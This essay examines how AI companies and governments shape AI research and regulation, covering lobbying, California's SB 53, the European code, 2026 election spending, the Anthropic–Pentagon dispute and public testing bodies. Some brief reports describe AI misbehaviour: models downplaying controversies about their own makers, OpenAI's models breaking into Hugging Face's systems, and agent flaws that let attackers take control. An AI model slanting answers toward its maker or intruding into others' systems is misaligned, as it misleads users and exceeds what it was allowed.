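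*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested whether AI models from seven companies played down controversies about their own makers. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI did, and the effect was about four times as large for xAI as for OpenAI. For xAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic, an effect as large as the one observed would occur by chance at most about once in a million tries. The result does not show whether anyone intended the bias, but it matters because many people now ask chatbots about the companies that built them.

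### How honest research can mislead

A company can influence what people know without anyone faking a result. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), an earlier essay by the team behind the social media study, describes several ways. The simplest is to publish good news and keep bad news private. Another is to fund researchers whose views already suit the company, without interfering in their work.

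Suppose 100 researchers study why a chatbot harms some of its users, and each publishes one paper a year. Half blame the users' habits and half blame the product's design. The chatbot's developer then funds 20 of those who blame the users, which lets each of them publish three papers a year. Researchers who blame the users now publish 90 papers a year and the others publish 50, so 64% of the papers blame the users, even though no researcher has changed their mind or written anything they don't believe.

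The choice of statistical standard can also affect a study's conclusions. The essay describes a study in which Meta's researchers accepted evidence of benefits to well-being at a lenient p-value threshold of 0.1. (A lower p-value means that chance is a less likely explanation.) A study of the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated, found that leaving the platform was associated with 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015 before a correction for testing many outcomes at once and 0.076 after it, so the researchers treated the effect as not significant, although it would have met the threshold in the well-being study. The correction was good practice, and the problem is the looser standard in the well-being study.

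The clearest sign of company influence on research may be the topics that get little study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. Company research increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems after release, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical use or copyright.

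The companies may be avoiding such research because it could help someone sue them. But only 6% of the universities' papers dealt with these problems, so the companies' motives cannot be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues point to outsiders' lack of access to the companies' records of how people use their products, which they would need to study these problems.

### How companies reach lawmakers

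Regulatory capture occurs when public policy is steered towards the interests of the industry it is meant to govern. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use the term only when a policy goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence. A law that companies helped to write is therefore not capture if it serves the public interest.

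In 17 interviews, AI policy experts most often mentioned six channels of influence. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Warning that rules would let China win an AI race |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
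| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing critics who have never built a model |
| Influence through the media | 7 | |

Only four of the experts named donations as an important channel of influence, but the interviews took place in early 2024, before the industry's largest campaign groups existed. Some experts worried more than others about former officials taking industry jobs. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who joined the AI company Mistral as a shareholder and adviser and lobbied for an exemption in the European Union's AI Act that would have helped the company.

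Companies also have far more lobbyists than their critics do. Industry hired 85% of the people who lobbied on AI in Washington in 2023. Most of the experts nevertheless thought that industry had not yet captured American AI policy.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed and call the situation an emergency. They sorted methods of capture into 27 types and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications. The list is useful for recognising such methods, but it can't show how common or successful they are, and Birhane and colleagues do not claim that it does. They also count cases in which companies break existing laws or stretch their meaning. A company that ignores a privacy law has not captured the regulator, unless the regulator then leaves it unpunished.

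Lévesque told Queen's University, in *New professor probes AI's power dynamics*, that power within the industry shapes the rules "long before law catches up". Lobbyists have much less to do if lawmakers already see AI as a race, or safety as a matter for engineers.

### California's Senate Bill 53

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. While its successor, SB 53, was pending, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom recommending that California align its rules with those of other democracies. The company's public announcement, *OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* (2025), warned of a "patchwork of state rules" and asked readers to imagine such rules holding back the companies that helped win the space race.

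The request in OpenAI's letter was narrower than the letter's rhetoric. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI wanted California to presume that a company complied with the state's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI also proposed giving weight to companies' agreements with the US government's centre for AI standards. A week before the letter, OpenAI had announced that it would sign the European code.

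There was a reasonable case for presuming that companies that signed the European code complied with SB 53. Filing two sets of paperwork for the same risk costs money and may not make anyone safer, and the code is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. But California would have had to show that a signatory was breaking the state's rules, and it would have depended on a code it could not amend. Agreements with the federal centre were a weaker substitute because they were voluntary.

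Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The final law gives companies a small part of the harmonisation OpenAI wanted by letting state officials accept a suitable federal incident-reporting system in place of California's own, but it does not treat signing the European code as compliance. Legislators dropped an earlier draft's requirement for yearly independent audits from 2030. The main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

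In August 2026, the month after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety laws. Hugging Face's chief executive had already called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks. OpenAI's proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security. California's SB 53 mostly defines serious incidents by death, injury or the risk of catastrophe, so it was unclear whether the law covered a break-in that hurt nobody.

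The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes this as a reversal. The change was large, but "fought" is a little strong, because in the 2025 letter OpenAI asked for an easier way to comply, not for the bill's defeat. OpenAI also backed four other California bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. One would create a framework for independent safety assessments and another would set standards for AI auditors, which comes close to what legislators had removed the year before.

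OpenAI's proposed amendment would have cost it less than a company with no monitoring in place. OpenAI has described expanding its monitoring of models during training and evaluation, so the amendment would have largely turned its existing practice into law. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want such rules because they force competitors to meet the same standard without requiring the large companies to spend more. But a legal duty is harder to drop than a company policy. If the amendment had been in force in July, OpenAI would have been the first company held accountable for violating it.

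### The European code of practice

Independent experts drafted the European code over several rounds, taking comments from companies, academics and campaigners. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

Birhane and colleagues, citing other researchers, write that the drafters weakened the code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. The companies took part in the drafting and had an interest in a lighter code, but this does not prove that they caused the change. Governments were also calling for simpler rules. The companies did have good access to officials. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European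 Commission held in 2023.

The final European code still asks for outside evaluation, which California's law leaves optional. If the industry had completely captured the drafting, that request is one of the first things it would have wanted to remove. However, companies may decline to sign the code, while California's weaker rule applies to every large developer.

### Are calls for regulation a way to keep rivals out?

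In the classic theory of regulatory capture, established companies welcome strict rules because newcomers cannot afford to follow them. Critics of AI regulation often accuse AI companies of this. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

The theory has some merit, because a rule with a fixed cost favours the largest companies even if it exempts the smallest. A cost of $10 million a year would equal about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue, which is about $68 billion a year at its recent rate. It would equal 1.7% for a rival with revenue of $600 million, just above California's threshold. OpenAI also has a reason to want such an advantage. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, told The Next Web that open models, many of them Chinese, were only months behind and that American companies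 would need much better ones "to fend them off".

There is little support for the theory that AI companies seek regulation to keep out competitors. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, and only three discussed the use of rules against competitors. One thought such barriers were irrelevant because training a model already costs billions of dollars. Another said that developers had not yet made enough money from their products to care, which is no longer true. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. Some AI companies that supported regulation in public have been much less supportive in private.

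Accusations of regulatory capture can also serve private interests. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses that term for the tactic of alleging capture to defeat a rule. Wei and colleagues doubt that some of these accusations are sincere, including those from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns shares in many AI companies.

The details of a proposal are better evidence of whose interests it serves than the identity of its supporters. A rule deserves suspicion if it requires only what its advocate already does, costs every company the same and overrides stricter laws elsewhere. If the burden instead grows with the power of the model, it falls mostly on the leading developers. Lehane said that a national law should include a way to impose a pause, which could stop OpenAI from training its most valuable product. He has given few details, so the proposal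 places no burden on OpenAI yet. SB 53 cost Anthropic little money, because the company already published most of what the law requires, but it gave Anthropic's staff new rights to report the company and exposed it to fines.

### Why lawmakers still have to ask

Lawmakers cannot simply keep companies out of the discussion. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had the most complete record of what the models had done and which warnings people had missed. Without that knowledge, a legislator might require the wrong kind of monitoring, but one who relied on OpenAI alone might write a rule that fitted OpenAI's systems and overlooked failures the company preferred not to discuss. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers, knowing they lack expertise, turn to those who have it, even though the companies that supply it have their own interests.

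The congressional staffer who discussed competitors also told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details because they have all the figures. "It feels like you're just losing," the staffer said. The staffer also described a hearing at which former officials, by then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed helpful knowledge of cybercrime with points that suited their employer, and nobody in the room could easily separate the two.

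Academics are an imperfect alternative to company researchers. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought companies doing risky research should be more academic, while another said the AI safety community tends to doubt that traditional universities produce much good research. Companies have the data and many of the best people, so independent researchers often need their cooperation.

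The Berkman Klein Center's *Smoke and Mirrors?* summarises Lévesque's remedies as building up the public sector's own capacity, making better use of private expertise and considering a wider range of policies. Wei and colleagues add independent funding for research and better access for civil society groups. Companies would still be included under these measures, but lawmakers would have other people to ask, who could tell them when a company's answer was incomplete.

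### The 2026 midterm elections

Companies can fund efforts to replace lawmakers they cannot persuade. In the United States, super PACs may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs led the spending on AI in 2026. Leading the Future opposed state regulation, and its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes that side's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push for them. The other network, Public First, supported candidates who favoured stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced in February that it was giving Public First $20 million.

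In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Sledge reported for The Intercept on spending by the two networks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises his findings, the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that (42%) supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had written an AI safety bill. He lost the Democratic primary in June.

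In its advertisements against Bores, Leading the Future said little about AI safety and instead attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company co-founded by one of the group's donors, Joe Lonsdale. American immigration agents use Palantir's software, so the job was likely to anger Democratic voters in Manhattan. Habermas saw the same technique in public relations, where a business hides its own interest.

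Bores might have lost anyway, and both sides spent heavily, so the result cannot show what the money achieved. He said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The spending may also have influenced politicians elsewhere, because a state legislator considering an AI bill now knows the bill could bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising.

The networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, and its network still reported $34 million in cash. It had passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

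Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November, including their biggest bet, a candidate in South Carolina, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so many of these Republicans would probably have lost whatever they thought about AI. Public First therefore read too much into the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, but that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

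OpenAI's position on regulation is hard to reconcile with the donations of its president, Greg Brockman. The company asked California for stricter rules in August, two months after a group Brockman helped fund opposed the legislator who wrote a similar law in New York. OpenAI can reply that Brockman gave his own money, and that both he and the company want one national law instead of fifty state ones. But Brockman's stake in OpenAI gives him a personal reason to oppose state laws that could reduce its value.

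Anthropic's gift to Public First also creates a conflict of interest, even if one agrees with the gift's aims, because the group campaigns for rules that would bind its donor. If Anthropic opposes a rule that would be costly to it alone, the group will have to choose between supporting the rule and protecting its chances of another donation.

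## Government bodies that regulate, buy and promote AI

Elected governments can claim to speak for the public in a way that no company, trustee or campaign group can, because voters can remove them and legislatures and courts can overrule them. Their officials have a public mandate, meaning authority from an election or a statute to act for everyone. An impartial mandate requires the decision-maker to have no stake in the result, but governments now have several stakes in AI.

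In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer law against AI companies while other agencies buy their products. The armed forces and intelligence services are unusual customers because they use AI to exercise power over people, so limits on AI also limit them. The Commerce Department promotes American AI abroad, restricts the export of AI chips, and houses the federal body that tests AI models for danger.

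The US government also earns money from the industry. In August 2025 the chip makers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China, in return for export licences. Officials are supposed to refuse a licence when a sale would harm national security, but under this deal the government loses revenue each time they refuse one.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

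These roles came into conflict in 2026. The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack targets without human intervention. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

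That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that its concerns were "understandable", and gave him three days to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later noted that the first threat treated the company as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

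Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation came the following week, under two statutes. The written justification was a four-page memorandum by an under secretary, Emil Michael, dated three days after the announcements. In it, Michael warned of "backdoors" and complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei draft contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here."

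Congress wrote these laws to guard against sabotage. One defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each statute. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand, and misapplied the law. She struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government's lawyers had already given up much of Hegseth's position, conceding that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. They also told the court that the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even as a general tool for writing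 military software, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the second statute, had seemed more sympathetic to the government from the start. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But Judge Karen Henderson called the department's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026) in the regulatory news service MLex.

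On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon, with Henderson dissenting. The majority said the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also raised the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

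The two judgments differ less about the technology than they seem to. Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic has no control over a model after delivering it. The appeals court worried about what the company might build into a model beforehand, which is a real possibility with any supplier. But the department and its cloud providers test each version before they use it, and the memorandum never explained why those tests would miss a hidden limit. The department therefore singled out Anthropic because it distrusted the company, and much of that distrust arose because Anthropic had objected in public.

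The Pentagon can for now keep Claude out of its own systems and defence work. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that it had already planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by that month. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Kevin Frazier, a critic of the decision, objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed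 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

### Who spoke for the public?

The government argues that soldiers answer to officials and officials answer to voters, while Amodei answers to neither. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier who can withhold a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. Michael said, for example, that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a limit. Whoever is right about the ethics, a commander under attack should not have to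 wait for a supplier to answer a call.

The principle also matters beyond this dispute. If one company may forbid the use of its products in autonomous weapons, another may forbid the use of its products to help an ally whose cause its executives dislike. Voters would have no say in either decision.

Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its own product. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. He said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Because the Pentagon could buy elsewhere, Anthropic's refusal to sell was not a veto. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

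The refusal is also some of the best evidence that Anthropic will put a stated principle ahead of money. The contract was small for a company of its size, but Amodei knew about the threatened designation when he refused, and the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Anthropic also benefited, because Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend. But nobody could have counted on that, so it could not have been much of a reason to refuse.

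According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic's supporters in court included 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians, while one brief supported the government. The number of briefs on each side is a poor measure of what the public wants, and some of Anthropic's supporters had interests of their own, such as the trade associations whose members sell technology to the government. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief, and their support is more persuasive because their employers could gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

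The department and Anthropic were arguing about different decisions. The government has the better claim to decide whether the country should have autonomous weapons, and Anthropic has the better claim to decide what it sells. The department could have respected both claims by buying from someone else, but it went much further. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that "falls out of favor" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

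Neither side had asked the public about the two uses. The "all lawful uses" standard leaves the department's own lawyers to decide what is lawful wherever Congress has not, so it is less democratic than it sounds. American agencies have bought location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. This matters more now because an AI model can read all of the records, while analysts could read only a few. A Pentagon directive on weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can change its own directive.

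A court can decide only whether the punishment was legal. Settling the underlying question requires a statute on each use, passed after open debate. For weapons, it also requires independent trials that measure how often the systems choose the wrong target. If Congress authorised autonomous weapons after seeing such results, Anthropic could still decline to supply them but could no longer argue that the law had failed to keep up. If Congress prohibited them, the department would have no grounds to object to Anthropic's refusal.

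### The American and British testing bodies

The Pentagon had enormous power over Anthropic as a customer, while the public bodies that test AI models for danger have very little over anyone.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and made it the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. He also told it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. These two jobs can conflict, because a CAISI report that an American model is dangerous would give foreign governments a good reason to regulate it.

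CAISI's best-known early report suited both its job of evaluating AI models and its job of promoting American AI. In September 2025 it found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. That may well have been true, but an equally harsh report on an American model would be better evidence of CAISI's independence.

The centre cannot order a company to hand over a model. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed voluntarily in August 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release. Under this arrangement, CAISI's testers found two flaws in a ChatGPT agent in 2025 that could have let an attacker take control of it, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Both sides wanted those flaws fixed, but a voluntary agreement is under much more strain when the testers think a company should hold back a profitable model.

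Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, says it is not a regulator, and it does not certify models as safe. In April 2024, almost six months after Britain's AI summit, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not given the institute the early access to their models that ministers had announced there. Access improved later that year. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a law that would make the companies' commitments binding and the institute more independent of ministers, but the government put off the bill through 2025.

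Both institutes have published findings about named models, including a joint report in late 2024 on pre-release tests of a version of Claude. But in May 2024 the British institute identified the models it had tested only by colours, so nobody could use the results to choose between products. An institute has a reason to be tactful about a company's models if it needs that company's goodwill to test the next one. Taxpayer funding gives it an advantage over private evaluators, because a developer can cut off its access to models but can't stop it from paying its staff.

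The AI Security Institute belongs to the British department that also tries to attract AI investment. On the day ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. An agreement with OpenAI that July covered investment in infrastructure, the use of AI in government and the sharing of technical information with the institute. A minister who hopes OpenAI will build data centres in Britain may not welcome a highly critical report from the institute on the company's latest model.

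Staff move in both directions between the government institutes and AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had worked at OpenAI before that. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic. Governments can hardly avoid recruiting from the companies, but moves from government to the companies are harder to justify. A waiting period would help, but because the companies pay so much more than governments, a long one might deter people from entering public service at all.

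### David Sacks's investments

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. He was a "special government employee", a status that lets people work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their outside jobs, so he stayed at his investment firm, Craft Ventures.

Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in a particular matter that affects their own finances. The law does not cover the president, vice-president or members of Congress. The official who appointed them can waive the rule if the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of their work. Sacks received two waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. He and his firm had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency investments, about $85 million of it his own.

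In November 2025 The New York Times reported that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 (63%) of them in AI-related companies that his policies could help. His filings classed hundreds of these companies as software or hardware companies, although they advertised themselves as AI businesses. The public documents did not give the value of his remaining investments, so readers could not check whether it was "not so substantial".

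Sacks disputed the paper's claims. His spokeswoman said he had followed the rules, that government ethics officials had told him which kinds of AI investment to sell, and that the job had cost him money. His supporters said a government without people who understand the industry would make worse policy. Some of the criticism also concerned more than conflicts of interest. Sacks favoured letting Nvidia sell more chips abroad, which benefited Nvidia, but an official who helps a company he has no stake in may do so because he agrees with it.

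The sales count in Sacks's favour, since he gave up large holdings and any later gains on them. But he still had a conflict of interest in Thompson's sense. He was advising on rules for an industry in which he had hundreds of investments, and the White House he worked for decided that this was acceptable. Britain asked more of Ian Hogarth, the investor who led its AI task force in 2023. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building the largest AI models or safety tools for them. Sacks has since left the post, but the waiver rule is unchanged. Publishing the value of the holdings an official keeps, and giving the decision on waivers to an ethics office that the president cannot overrule, would answer most of the objections without excluding investors from government.

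### Investigators who can demand answers

Some public bodies do not need a company's goodwill. On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which summarises the first report of the demands. The agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, and planned to question executives and send demands to other AI organisations. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

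If a company ignores such a demand, a court can order it to comply. The FTC therefore has a right, which evaluators such as METR lack, to see documents that the company would prefer to keep private. Its power to act on those documents is narrower, because it has to show that the company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, for example by advertising safeguards that it knew did not work. It has no general power to stop the release of a dangerous model that a company has described honestly.

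By the end of October the investigation had produced demands but no public findings. The news about testimony came on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares, and investors still paid $83 a share, above the company's range of $70 to $78, so they evidently did not expect the inquiry to be very expensive. An earlier FTC inquiry into OpenAI, which began in 2023, led to no public case in the following two years. The agency's study of AI partnerships was more productive. It compelled Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information, and in January 2025 its staff reported that the cloud companies' investments gave them rights to be consulted and required the AI developers to spend much of the money on the investors' services.

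The FTC's independence is open to doubt. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners. That July his AI Action Plan included a review of the agency's earlier investigations for any that "unduly burden AI innovation", and in December the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service. The agency might be lenient with the industry, or it might target a company that the president has called "radical left". Targeting seems less likely because OpenAI received the same demands as that company. If the FTC made a finding that hurt a company the White House favours, that would be evidence against leniency.

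California's investigation of OpenAI's restructuring has achieved the most so far. The attorney general could demand records and sue under charity law, so OpenAI accepted the conditions in the memorandum. Charity law does not give the attorney general the same power over Anthropic, which has always been a company, and SB 53 does not give the state power to approve model releases.

Congressional committees can summon almost anyone, take testimony under oath and publish it, but they cannot fine a company or block a model without new legislation. The majority usually controls subpoenas, so minority members can only write letters. Even the House committee that asked Sam Altman about OpenAI's conflicts of interest would need a subpoena to force an answer. Publicity sometimes gets results faster. In September 2025, parents who blamed chatbots for their teenage children's deaths testified to a Senate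 subcommittee. Hours before the hearing, OpenAI announced plans to estimate users' ages and restrict what ChatGPT says to minors. The timing suggests the hearing at least hurried the announcement. Committees have their own conflicts of interest, since their members need campaign money and the AI industry has a lot of it, but rivalry between the parties gives some members a motive to ask awkward questions.

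### Separating the promoter from the regulator

The United States has dealt with this kind of double role before. A 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging a commercial nuclear power industry and regulating its safety. By the early 1970s, critics, including some of the commission's own experts, said managers were playing down doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would work. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research, promotion and nuclear weapons to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

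The split did not change attitudes immediately, partly because many of the same staff moved to the new regulator. After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulator's work. Supporters of nuclear power make the opposite complaint, that a regulator that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity will delay good projects for too long. In 2024 Congress told the commission to take more account of the benefits of nuclear energy.

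Following this precedent for AI would mean moving CAISI's testing from the Commerce Department to a regulator with no duty to help sales. That regulator would also need the power to demand a model and delay its release, because separation alone would make the tester more independent but leave it weak. Reactor owners pay fees that cover most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, but they cannot choose a different regulator, which avoids the problem that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. The commissioners have fixed terms, but Trump dismissed one in June 2025, so these terms protect them only if the courts enforce them.

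A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to submit to government evaluation before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that did not comply. But it would assign the evaluations to the Energy Department, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional role and has AI projects of its own.

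Even completely separating the government's role as a regulator of AI from its roles as a buyer and promoter would not have resolved the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors and has no authority over nuclear weapons. An AI regulator with similar limits could decide whether Claude was safe to sell to a hospital, but Congress would still have to decide how the armed forces may use it.
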